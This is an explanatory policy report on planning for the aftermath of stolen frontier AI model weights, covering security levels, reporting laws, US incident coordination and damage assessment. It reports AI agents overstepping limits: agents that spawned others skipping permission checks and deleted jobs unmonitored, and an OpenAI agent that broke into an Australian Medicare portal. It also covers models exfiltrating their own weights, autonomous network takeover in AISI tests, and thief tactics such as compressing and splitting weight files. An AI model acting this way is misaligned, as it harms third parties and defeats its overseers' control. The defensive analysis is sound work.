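# Planning for the aftermath of frontier AI model weight theft

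## Model weights, their theft and the case for planning for it

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained artificial intelligence (AI) model. Anyone with the weights and suitable chips can run the model. A frontier model is among the most capable of its time, and its weights are what a foreign intelligence service or criminal group would most want to copy from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

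Most work on weight security concerns how to prevent theft. Planning for the aftermath is a newer subject. It covers how governments and developers would work out what the thief took, fix software that the model could attack, identify the culprit and decide what to release next. The American research organization RAND (2024), whose study of weight security is still the standard reference, described such planning as important but left it outside the study's scope.

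### What a thief takes

A developer trains a model by feeding it enormous amounts of data and repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, to improve its output. RAND estimated that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took thousands of GPU-years (GPUs are the chips that do most AI computing). It cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The final weights hold the result of all that training in a file measured in terabytes, small enough to fit on one large hard drive.

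Using a trained model to produce output, called inference, is far cheaper than training one. RAND put the cost of inference at under half a cent per thousand tokens, where a token is a word or part of one. At that price, the money spent training GPT-4 would pay for about 16 trillion tokens of output. These figures date from 2024, but the gap between training and inference costs is why the weights are worth stealing.

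According to RAND, besides the weights, the thief needs only computing power for inference and the model's architecture, which is the structure the weights fit into. An engineer can memorize the architecture, and a thief might also infer it from the weights.

Model weights are large, which helps the defender somewhat. Copying a two-terabyte file out over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes about four and a half hours, or more than eighteen days if the developer caps outgoing traffic at a hundredth of that speed. But a developer that sells access cannot simply keep the weights offline, because customers expect the model to answer over the internet at any hour.

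Stealing model weights means copying a file, which leaves the original in place. The developer's model keeps working, customers notice nothing, and no missing file reveals the theft. The developer also cannot take the copy back. A company can cancel a stolen password because it only works on the company's own systems, but stolen weights run on the thief's machines without contacting the developer, and the thief can make more copies in an afternoon.

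The stolen copy also comes without most of the safeguards that a developer uses to prevent misuse. The central worry in ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026), an Israeli news report, is that hostile groups could run a stolen model without some of its safety mechanisms and with no supervision by its developer. Filters and monitoring run on the developer's servers, so they are not copied with the weights. The training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests is part of the weights, but someone who holds them can usually remove it with further training.

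Anthropic's 2026 models show how much can depend on filters that are separate from the weights and would not be stolen with them. The company sells Fable 5 generally but offers Mythos 5 by invitation because of its hacking ability. The two models have identical weights, but Fable 5 has broader filters, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's own risk assessment. A thief who copied Fable 5's weights would therefore also have Mythos 5.

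### Distillation, trade secrets and borrowed access

Weight theft and other ways of taking something from an AI developer differ in what the taker ends up with and in whether the developer can stop it. News coverage often conflates them.

Distillation means training a model on another model's outputs, which copies abilities without taking weights. Anthropic uses the term "distillation attack" only when someone systematically extracts transcripts without permission, getting around controls such as regional restrictions, to train a separate model. The blogger thezvi quotes this definition in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic counts an attack as successful if it yields roughly 10,000 transcripts or more and produces a real improvement in areas such as coding, hacking or biology, according to ai.rud.is. In September 2026 the company named Moonshot and DeepSeek among the Chinese laboratories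 it accuses of copying its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026).

The distiller gets an imitation that may be weaker than the original and that took chips and time to train. The developer can also make its model's outputs less useful for training, but no comparable measure works on weights that have already been stolen. Anthropic shortens and paraphrases the reasoning that outsiders can see. ai.rud.is reports that when Anthropic trained other models on such transcripts, the gains fell clearly in coding and hacking, with mixed results in biology.

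Algorithmic secrets are the methods behind a model, such as its architecture, its training techniques, and the choice and preparation of its data. RAND judges them harder to guard than weights because they take up far less space and many more employees need to know them. Someone who steals them still has to pay for a training run, but can apply them to every later model. Stolen weights can be used immediately but become outdated, so a thorough intruder would want both the weights and the secrets.

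People can also use a model without authorization through its normal interface. In April 2026 an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors at data-labeling companies had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a credential that lets software send requests to a model. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, they had access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, for about two weeks. Nobody took the weights. Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes of learning about it, which would have been impossible if the contractors had a copy of the weights. Such access can still enable distillation, and thezvi's main worry about the episode was that someone might have used the key for that.

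### How well developers protect their weights

RAND sorts attackers into five classes by skill and resources, and defines a security level for each. A company reaches a level when it can probably keep out that class of attacker. The classes are thresholds along a continuum, so a real attacker may fall between two of them.

| Security level | Attackers that a company at this level can probably keep out |
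|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading hacking organizations, mostly those of states |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the few most capable states |

On December 4, 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews put both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. The newspaper relied on two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify the story (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, told the paper that neither is "even fully at Rand SL-3". Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems.

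That is a fair objection to the precise grade, since an outsider may miss controls that a company keeps private. It has less force against the larger point, which Anthropic itself has conceded. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report lists ten controls on access to weights, including limits on outgoing traffic, approval by two people and hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud accounts. The published version redacts caveats on six of the ten. Anthropic designed these protections against criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. It excluded sophisticated insiders and state attackers who use new chains of zero-days (software flaws that have no fix yet), and added that no frontier developer meets the higher bar of protecting against them. The public evidence about OpenAI is thinner and comes from the newspaper's sources and Rosen.

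The concession does not cover every state operation. An earlier Anthropic policy, quoted in the critical essay *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, promised protection against state programs that use broad, untargeted techniques, but not against a state that targets Anthropic in particular. Anthropic reasoned then that testing should show the model adding little to the harm such a state could already do. That was easier to believe before Mythos 5, which Anthropic kept from general release because the company's own tests showed a marked advance in offensive hacking. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, notes that the company's current policy recommends SL4 for the whole industry. By the *Financial Times* account, Anthropic is at least a full level below that.

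Anthropic does not expect the problem to get easier. New data centers, run by providers whose security varies, add places to attack. Models are improving faster than defenses. And when a developer closes a legitimate or semi-legitimate route to a model's capabilities, by checking customers more strictly or making transcripts less useful for distillation, stealing the weights becomes more attractive to those who used that route.

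### The public record

RAND cites two notable models that leaked by early 2024, Meta's language model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024, but it treats only one as a clear case of a top model permanently leaving its developer's control. Both companies had given copies to outsiders before the leak, so neither case involved a break-in at a frontier developer. By December 2025, no developer or government had publicly confirmed a theft through such a break-in. Faisal, writing a year later about this danger, mentions none.

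If thefts rarely become public, hearing of none is only weak evidence that none has happened. Suppose an analyst put the chance that some state had already copied a frontier model at 20 percent, and the chance that such a theft would have become public at 30 percent. Hearing nothing should lower the first estimate only to about 15 percent. Both inputs are invented, but any low rate of discovery gives a similar result.

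Anthropic's own incidents are a reason to think that the detection rate may be low. The contractors' use of Mythos Preview came to light through an outsider. In another case, which ai.rud.is recounts, an employee whose AI use the company did not log set an AI agent to work on a cluster of computers with very sensitive resources. The agent started others that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. The agents were discovered because of the deletion, since the monitoring did not cover them. A thief who copied weights from such a cluster would have good reason not to delete anything. These incidents were accidents and petty misuse, and weights have controls of their own, so they are only weak evidence about weight theft. They are still a reason not to infer much from the absence of reported thefts.

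### Why plan for a theft that nobody has confirmed

The case for planning holds even if theft is unlikely in any given year. If five developers each had a 3 percent annual chance of losing their weights, and the chances were independent, the probability of at least one theft within five years would be 1 − 0.97²⁵, or about 53 percent. Nobody knows the true annual figure, but one near zero is hard to defend because developers admit that they cannot reliably stop the most motivated and best-funded attackers.

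A thief can start using a stolen model within days. If a government waits until after the theft to settle who is in charge, which companies to warn and what its laws permit, it will still be deciding while the thief is at work. It could settle much of this in advance with little effort.

How much a theft matters depends on how far the stolen model is ahead of those anyone can download for free. According to ai.rud.is, the openly available GLM 5.3 is already as capable as Mythos 5. If that were generally true, a state would gain rather little from theft. But a thief inside a developer's network might also be able to take models that haven't been released. Anthropic's August report disclosed another system, "Model 2", whose theft thezvi thinks would be "extremely bad". In early December 2026 the US National Security Agency warned that unpublished discoveries by AI companies threaten current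 encryption, though American officials saw no immediate or widespread danger. A thief who took the model behind such a discovery could try to reproduce the discovery.

Some security specialists dislike this kind of planning because it may excuse weak protection. A company with a polished response plan could tell regulators that theft is inevitable and spend less on preventing it. This is tempting because some security measures would slow the development of new models. Rosen's list of what better security would take includes two such measures, isolating systems from outside networks and restricting what employees can reach (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). Companies could also use the statement "No frontier developer meets that bar" as an excuse, even though it is accurate.

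Still, a response plan is a poor substitute for security, since it can't get the weights back. It also depends on security measures, because investigators need access logs to establish what was taken, and a cap on outgoing traffic may give them days to interrupt the copying. As a precaution, regulators should not count a response plan toward a developer's security obligations. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, already wants the law to require more protection than the companies now provide.

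The harder objection is that a careful thief may never be noticed, in which case a plan that waits for a confirmed theft will never be used. This is largely correct, so the plan should include steps that don't require confirmation. Fixing vulnerable software, for example, is worth doing with or without proof of a theft. Other steps should begin on reasonable suspicion, with stronger evidence required for those that are more expensive or harder to reverse. A thief also has to use the model to profit from it, which creates further chances of discovery even if the copying went unnoticed.

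The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) notes that governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed. Planning for weight theft involves the same difficulty. A response plan written in 2026 may well be a poor fit for the models of 2028, which favors cheap preparations and frequent revision over large fixed commitments.

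### The thief who keeps the model and the thief who spreads it

A state that steals weights has good reasons to keep them to itself. Secrecy protects the advantage, hides the method of entry and avoids retaliation. China does this in *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast from 2025. The stolen model then has one holder, a state with its own data centers and intelligence services. Other governments can try to bargain with that state, punish it or restrict its supply of chips.

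A criminal or a disgruntled insider may instead sell the weights or post them online, as happened with Meta's model. Each user then has fewer resources than a state, and a model of several terabytes still needs expensive hardware to run well. But there are many users, most of them unknown, and punishing the original thief doesn't remove the copies. Defenses have to quickly reach everyone the model could harm.

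A state that would keep the weights secret is a more likely thief than a criminal group, because developers are close to SL3, the security level meant to stop criminals. But responders cannot count on the weights staying secret. The state's copy can leak through carelessness or a second theft, and a government that has fallen behind might publish a rival's model to destroy the rival's commercial advantage.

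## The first days: detection, containment and notification

A developer is likely to learn of a theft from an alarm or a tip. A surge in outgoing traffic might set off the alarm, as might an account opening weight files that its owner has no reason to use. The tip might come from an intelligence agency, a cloud provider or, as with the contractors who used Mythos Preview, an outsider. Neither proves that the weights were stolen, so the developer first has to find out whether they were.

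### Confirming the theft and keeping the evidence

Investigators compare the records of who opened the weight files with the records of what left the network. They look for transfers about the size of the weight file, but a thief inside the network can shrink the file first by storing each number less precisely, with some loss of quality. A two-terabyte file that takes eighteen days to send under a strict traffic cap would take less than five at a quarter of the size. The thief can also send the file in pieces by different routes. If the developer keeps its weights encrypted, investigators have to find out whether the thief also got the key, since the file is useless without it.

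Investigators will often be able to say only that the weights were probably stolen, because logs have gaps and skilled intruders delete or alter them. The people responsible for the response have to be ready to act without proof, or the rest of the response will wait on an investigation that could take months.

Matthews's *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack* cites 2022 guidance in which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warned that the first two days after an attack can bring confusion, failed communications and lost forensic evidence. Restarting a compromised machine, for example, wipes its memory, which may hold the only trace of the intruder's tools. Responders should copy memory and logs to a separate system before they clean anything. They should also use phones and accounts outside the company's network, because an intruder who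 reads the company's email will learn of the discovery as soon as staff discuss it there.

### Expelling the intruder or watching

Removing the intruder immediately limits further losses, but it also reveals that the developer has noticed. If the developer misses another entrance, the intruder can come back and be more careful. Watching for a while may reveal other entrances, the machines that received the stolen weights and perhaps who is behind the operation. Meanwhile, the intruder can take something else, such as the company's training methods or an unreleased model's checkpoint (a copy saved at one point in training).

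Whether to cut the intruder's connection or keep watching depends mostly on whether the copying has finished. While the weights are still leaving, the developer should cut the connection, even if investigators could learn more by waiting. This is worth doing even after eighty percent of the file has been copied. A model passes its input through many layers in sequence, and with a block of layers missing it produces mostly nonsense until someone pays for a lot more training.

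Once the intruder has copied all of a model's weights, expelling them no longer protects that model, so there is more reason to watch them before acting. Watching is still risky unless the developer can first move its other models and its research out of reach without the intruder noticing, which is hard. It also needs an end date and one named person who can stop it early. When the developer acts, it should close every known entry point at the same time, cancelling access keys and rebuilding compromised machines, so that the intruder has no time to establish access elsewhere.

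American policy leaves this choice open. Under the White House's *Presidential Policy Directive* (2016), known as PPD-41, federal responders balance the needs of the investigation and of national security against the victim's need to get back to normal. The FBI leads the investigation and gains from watching the intruder, while the Department of Homeland Security leads technical help and gains from a quick cleanup. The directive gives neither agency new legal powers, and neither could use it to make a company leave an intruder in place, so in practice the developer decides.

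### Reporting duties

Neither of the two American state laws on frontier AI requires a developer to report a weight theft that has not yet hurt anyone. A European code does. The Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) stock-market rule may also require a report, though for the benefit of investors.

| Rule | Who receives the report | Deadline | Does a theft that has hurt nobody count? |
|---|---|---|---|
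| California's SB 53 | State Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | A new state office | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred | No |
| EU code of practice, for developers that signed it | The EU's AI Office | 5 days after becoming aware | Yes, on a natural reading |
| SEC rule, for listed companies | The public | 4 business days after finding the incident material | Yes, if it matters to investors |

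*California SB 53* (2025) covers unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their exfiltration, only if it "results in death or bodily injury". The law's 24-hour deadline for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury applies only to incidents that already meet the definition, so it would not catch a dangerous theft early. A partial exception covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A model that exfiltrated its own weights might therefore qualify without anyone being hurt, but an ordinary theft by people would not.

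A developer could still tell California voluntarily, but it might hesitate because the report could become public. The law exempts reports of "critical safety incidents" from public-records requests, and a theft without injuries doesn't count as one. Other exemptions, such as those for trade secrets, may protect a voluntary report, but a lawyer should check this before any theft occurs.

New York's legislature first passed a stronger reporting rule. Under the original text, as summarized by the National Law Review, developers had to report a theft of weights if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The 72-hour deadline ran from when the developer had enough facts for a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred. The governor negotiated an amendment and signed it in March 2026, according to the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI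 Models*. The amended law covers access to weights "resulting in death or injury", as the encyclopedia entry *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* puts it. The 72 hours now start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, as set out in the governor's memo quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), so a developer that is slow to make that determination has more time to report.

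The European Commission's (2025) code of practice for general-purpose AI is much closer to what a response plan needs. Signing is voluntary, but OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed. The code lists exfiltration of weights as a serious cybersecurity breach, separately from deaths and injuries, and defines it as unauthorized access to weights or their transfer from secure storage. The reporting period begins once the developer reasonably suspects a breach. The developer can file an initial report that notes what it doesn't yet know, then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident.

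The code covers "serious incidents", but where the EU's AI Act defines a term, the Act's definition prevails. DLA Piper (2025) quotes that definition, which requires actual harm, such as a death or serious damage to property. A developer that wanted to stay quiet could therefore argue that a theft without visible harm is not a serious incident. The argument is strained because the code explicitly names exfiltration, but the Commission could rule it out with a sentence of guidance.

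A 2022 US federal law calls for critical infrastructure companies to report substantial cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours, but reporting under it remains voluntary until a final rule takes effect. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) gave September as the expected date for that rule. On September 28, Poireault's *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (2026) still described it as forthcoming, with key details uncertain. AI developers will have to see whether the final text covers them.

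### A market deadline and a secret investigation

Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, so the SEC rule now applies to it. *SEC cybersecurity disclosure rules 2026 update* summarizes the rule as requiring a company to publicly describe a material cyber incident, including its nature, scope and timing. An incident is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. Weight theft would seem to qualify easily at a company whose main asset is its models. But if a state stole the weights and hid its copy, the company would lose no customers to it, so an executive could honestly doubt in the first week that the theft will affect revenue.

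Suppose a company's security alarm goes off on a Monday. By Wednesday, investigators believe the intruder has taken the entire weights file, and on Thursday executives decide that the theft is material to investors. A public filing is then due the following Wednesday, but the FBI wants three weeks to watch the intruder. The company may leave out technical details that would hinder its response, but the thief would learn from even a vague filing that the company knows about the theft.

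The US Attorney General can delay disclosure under the rule by telling the SEC in writing that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. An informal request from an FBI agent is not enough. The rule as adopted in 2023 allows a delay of up to 30 days, then another 30, and a final 60 in extraordinary circumstances. In this example, the Attorney General would have less than a week to understand the theft and sign, so the Justice Department and the developers should agree in advance on the form of the request and who will handle it.

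The four days run from the company's finding that the theft is material, and the SEC requires companies to reach that finding without unreasonable delay. A company that put it off because officials asked would bear the legal risk itself. Even during a lawful delay, executives who know about the theft can't trade, and the company can't safely sell new shares. If it suddenly bars hundreds of employees from trading, some will guess that something is wrong.

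The European report is due five days from Wednesday, on the next Monday, two days before the SEC filing. Its deadline is also harder to move, because the US Attorney General has no power over a report to the EU's AI Office. The code lets developers redact their general safety reports where national security laws require it, but for incident reports it mentions only redactions that other EU law requires. Its deadlines allow for unspecified "exceptional circumstances", which might cover a request from the US government. A US government that wants to respond covertly should settle this with the EU in advance, or assume that a few European officials will know within a week.

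### The Medicare portal breach

A deadline also does little good if the warning goes to an inbox nobody monitors. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance system. The Australian government later released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the break-in, which makes it good evidence on delay, even though it was not a weight theft and the intruder was the AI developer's own system.

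According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards, to research medical spending. On June 19 the agent hacked into the portal and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12, after reviewing billions of past test and training runs. On September 10 the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible, at an address meant for security tips from the public. OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patient records.

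Staff found the email almost 36 hours later, in a daily sweep of the inbox. They began checking the claim after the weekend and confirmed the flaw on September 15. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials found out nine days after the email and three months after the breach. The prime minister openly criticized the delay, according to *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (Kobie, 2026).

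More than half of the three months passed before OpenAI had documented the breach, and no reporting law could have shortened that period. The company then took at least 29 days to send an email. A five-day limit like the EU's, counted from August 12, would have required OpenAI to notify Canberra by August 17. The government was responsible for the last nine days of delay, most of which could have been avoided if OpenAI had already had a duty officer's number.

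A developer whose weights were stolen would be the victim and might call for help sooner, though it would also have to worry about its investors. One case can't show which motive would be stronger. But the recipients' lack of preparation is probably common. *Adopted, Not Rehearsed* (Hinton, 2026) reports that in a survey of more than 1,800 security professionals by the industry association ISACA, 48 percent said that their organization had no playbook for AI incidents or that they didn't know of one.

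### Who coordinates in Washington

In the United States, officials would handle a warning through a system designed for conventional hacking. PPD-41 applies its strongest procedures to "significant" cyber incidents, meaning those likely to cause demonstrable harm to national security, foreign relations or the economy, among other things. Because the harm only has to be likely, a theft could qualify before anyone is hurt, which is not the case under the state laws.

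The FBI then leads the investigation, the Department of Homeland Security leads technical help, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence leads intelligence support. They work together in a Cyber Unified Coordination Group, which two agencies can form and the victim company can join. A White House committee, the Cyber Response Group, coordinates policy above them. Federal responders generally let the victim decide when to notify other companies and the public. After a weight theft, a developer could therefore have to decide whether to warn its competitors that the same intruder may be inside their networks.

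The National Cyber Incident Response Plan of 2016 describes how agencies carry this out. CISA's *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update* (2024), released for public comment that December, carries a notice that it is not the government's final position, and Matthews still described it as a draft in November 2026. The draft ranks incidents by their expected consequences on a scale from level zero ("white") to level five ("black"). This scale suits an attack on a power grid better than a weight theft, whose consequences nobody knows in the first week. Officials could avoid arguing over the level by deciding now that a probable theft of frontier weights will be treated as level three, the level for a measurable effect on national security, until they learn more.

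PPD-41 names no body with expertise in AI, because it brings in specialists through the agencies responsible for particular sectors, such as energy or finance, and AI is not one of those sectors. FBI and CISA staff know how to trace and close an intrusion, but they may not know whether the stolen checkpoint is a finished model or how well a compressed copy would run. The developer does know, but its share price and legal liability may depend on the answers. The coordination group can already invite other agencies, so the government could, without a new law, give its own model testers a standing place in the group, such as those at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It could arrange their security clearances and access to developers' models beforehand.

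The existing agencies are also short of people. Geller (2026) reported in *CISA promises proactive defense in new strategic plan* that CISA was still recovering from major workforce cuts in October. In *National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross leaving the government*, Geller (2026) reported that Cairncross was leaving in November after clashing with other officials over AI security. An outsider may not even know who chairs the Cyber Response Group. The *Annex to the Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (Obama, 2016) gives the job to the White House cybersecurity coordinator "or an equivalent successor", but the White House abolished the coordinator's post in 2018. A developer should find out who chairs the group now and who the deputy is.

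## Assessing the damage

After closing the intrusion, responders still have to work out what the thief has, because most of their later decisions depend on it. In a damage assessment, they systematically establish what was taken, what it enables and how soon. Intelligence agencies write such assessments about leaked secrets, and much of their method also suits model weights.

### How intelligence agencies do it

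American agencies work from *Damage Assessments*, a directive of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). It dates from June 2014, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *DNI Issues New Policy on Leak Damage Assessments*. Agencies must assess the damage when they know or suspect that someone has compromised classified intelligence in a way that may damage national security. Starting an assessment on suspicion alone is a sensible rule for weight theft too.

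If the loss concerns only one agency, its head runs the assessment. Otherwise, the National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC), an ODNI office, coordinates a joint assessment by several agencies, according to its *Damage Assessments*. Defense One's *ODNI expected to shrink counterintelligence, counterterror centers* (2025) reported a plan to shrink or close the NCSC, but the center was still operating in 2026.

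The directive separates the inventory from the analysis. An "equity review" lists what the agencies may have lost, who produced it and which programs it could affect. The damage assessment also covers how the compromise happened, how long it lasted, whether a foreign service was involved, who else might obtain the material and what further harm will follow if nobody acts. After a weight theft, the developer could supply an inventory within days, and software companies could use it to start work while the analysis continues.

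An assessment has to estimate "actual or potential damage", so it covers both the known loss and the worst case, which it should state separately. Suppose a developer stores a model in 100 files. Investigators can prove from logs that an intruder copied 60 of them, but the logs don't cover the hours when the rest could have been copied. The known loss is 60 files, which won't run as a working model, and the worst case is all 100. Reporting an average of 80 would hide the possibility that the thief has a working model, because 80 files won't run either.

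The directive applies only to classified intelligence, so it doesn't require any agency to assess the theft of a commercial model unless the thief also took classified material. The White House could assign that duty now to the counterintelligence center, working with the Commerce Department's model testers. The directive lets affected agencies check a draft for factual accuracy. Giving the developer the same right to correct facts, while government analysts write the conclusions, would help with the developer's conflict of interest.

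### What the thief took

A developer keeps many versions of a model, so the damage depends partly on which one was stolen. Training software saves a checkpoint at regular intervals, and an early one may be much weaker than the finished model. A checkpoint from just before the final training stages has most of the model's knowledge but follows instructions poorly, a flaw that a competent state laboratory could fix. The latest checkpoint of an unreleased model may be stronger than any model on sale.

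Assessors can identify which version was stolen by matching file names and sizes in the access logs to the developer's storage records. A checkpoint meant for resuming training also holds running statistics about each weight, which can make it several times larger than the weights alone. A thief who took this larger checkpoint can continue the training run from where the developer saved it.

Whether the stolen copy is complete depends mainly on the weight files. The thief also needs some small files, such as the tokenizer, which converts text into the numbers that the model processes. If the thief didn't get one of these small files, that is little reassurance, because engineers can often reconstruct it.

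Other material may have left with the weights, and each kind changes the assessment differently.

| Material | What it gives the thief | Effect on the assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Inference code | Software that runs the model efficiently on many chips | Shorter time to use |
| Training data | Material for training another model | A longer-lasting loss |
| Research notes | Methods that also apply to later models | A loss that outlives the stolen model |
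| Credentials | A way back in, or into other companies | The theft may not be over |
| Lists of unfixed software flaws that the model has found | Targets that the thief can attack without running the model | No delay at all for those flaws |

A developer that uses its model to find flaws in other companies' software should store the results separately from the weights. Otherwise, one intrusion could give an attacker both the model and a list of flaws to exploit.

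### Bounding the loss from network logs

Investigators can use network logs to estimate the maximum amount of data an intruder could have taken, even when the logs don't show what was taken. Suppose the weights fill a 3-terabyte file and the developer's fastest outgoing connection carries 1 gigabyte per second. Sending the whole file would take at least 50 minutes. If the logs show that the intruder's only outside connection lasted 20 minutes, the intruder could have taken at most 1.2 terabytes, or 40 percent of the file.

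That rules out the original file, but a thief could still have sent a usable copy by first shrinking the weights to a quarter of their size. The smaller file would be 750 gigabytes and take twelve and a half minutes to send. Besides the network logs, assessors therefore need the activity records of the machines that held the weights, to see whether anyone ran a long compression job.

A gap in the logs weakens the conclusion more than its length suggests, because investigators can't rule out that data left at full speed throughout the gap and so have to assume it did. The table gives the resulting limits for the same connection and for one that the developer has capped at a hundredth of that speed.

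| Gap in the logs | Most that could leave at 1 gigabyte a second | Most that could leave at 10 megabytes a second |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 600 gigabytes, less than the compressed copy | 6 gigabytes |
| 50 minutes | 3 terabytes, the full file | 30 gigabytes |
| 6 hours | 21.6 terabytes, seven full copies | 216 gigabytes, under a third of the compressed copy |
| 4 days | 346 terabytes | 3.5 terabytes, the full file |

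A cap on outbound data transfer slows a thief and also makes the damage easier to assess afterwards. With a cap in place, investigators could lose six hours of logs and still show that no usable copy of the weights left over the network, whereas without one, everything could have been taken during a one-hour gap. This reasoning holds only if the cap covers every network route out, and it doesn't help if an employee carries out a drive.

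Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes a plan to collect and centralize logs of all critical AI-development activity and have AI search them for security threats and suspicious insiders. Such logs would make a damage assessment much more reliable. They would also be an obvious target for an intruder with administrator rights, so a second copy should go to storage where even administrators can't alter it.

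### The CIA's Vault 7 review

The CIA has had to assess a large theft without adequate logs. In March 2017, WikiLeaks began publishing material about the agency's hacking tools under the name Vault 7. That October, the CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) concluded that an employee had stolen between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes of data in the spring of 2016. The reviewers could not determine how much was taken because the network had no user activity monitoring or robust server auditing.

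The CIA learned of the theft from WikiLeaks, a year after it happened. The reviewers wrote that the agency might still not know about it if a state had taken the data and kept quiet.

They did draw one narrower conclusion from indirect evidence, judging with moderate confidence that WikiLeaks did not have the "Gold" folder, which held the finished versions of the tools. The folder was better protected and, at several terabytes, harder to copy out. WikiLeaks had also published older versions from elsewhere on the network, although the newer ones in Gold would have been easier to exploit.

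Missing logs would affect an AI developer's assessment in the same way. The developer could also reason from how well files were protected and how large they were, though several terabytes are less of an obstacle to a thief with a large portable drive than to one using a slow connection. If a state stole the weights and kept its copy secret, investigators would have no published sample to study, so they couldn't use the argument from what WikiLeaks published.

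The two kinds of loss also differ in how harm grows with quantity. Each stolen CIA document could do damage alone, so the estimated range in gigabytes gave some indication of the harm. But most of a model may be worth very little without the rest. If a developer's investigators estimated that a thief had taken between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes, and the model was 3 terabytes, the useful conclusion would be that the thief may have all of it.

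### What the model can do without safeguards

The developer still has its own copy of the stolen model, so assessors can test that. Tests of the public product would mislead them, because the thief's copy lacks its filters. Evaluations with the safeguards off are the nearest public measure of what a thief would have. For the same reason, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), since replaced, told testers to assume that weight theft was possible, to test models without safety mechanisms that could hide their abilities, and to allow for the further training and expert prompting available to a realistic attacker.

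The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published a test of this kind on December 1, 2026. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI Cyber and Autonomous Systems team, 2026) examined whether OpenAI's models could find a way into a well-secured company network on their own. In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview had become the first model to finish an easier test on a small, weakly defended network, and AISI recorded success in 3 of its 10 attempts. The new network, Zero Energy, has stronger defenses and no deliberately planted weakness, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

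Zero Energy imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. It has separate zones for corporate work, management and research, along with encrypted or signed internal traffic and automated protection on individual machines. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that each model started on a computer with hacking tools and a network connection but no account on the company's systems. The model had to obtain the scrambled password of the research zone's chief administrator account, which would give it control of the Windows machines there. AISI gave the models no guidance beyond this goal.

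| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The run counts come from Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier test networks.

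A setup error made the task easier than AISI intended. The router let a model disguise its traffic as coming from inside the network, so the model could reach protected internal services without first breaking into the internet-facing machines. The results are therefore good evidence that the models can take over a hardened network once they can reach its internal systems, but weaker evidence that they can get in from the internet.

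Other conditions favored the models. Nobody was watching the network or responding to alarms, some Windows protections were off for technical reasons, and the software lacked recent security updates. The network also used no cloud services, which is unusual today. But AISI noted that better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guiding the model could improve the results, and a state would have all of these. The thief would pay for its own chips and electricity, so the dollar figures only roughly indicate its costs.

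One test network can't represent every target. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI testing company Irregular, includes a suite of challenges in which models look for new flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63 percent of the easy challenges, 30 percent of the medium ones, 39 percent of the hard ones and none of the "elite" ones. A damage assessment would overstate what the thief has if it quoted only AISI's perfect score, and badly understate it if it quoted only the elite result.

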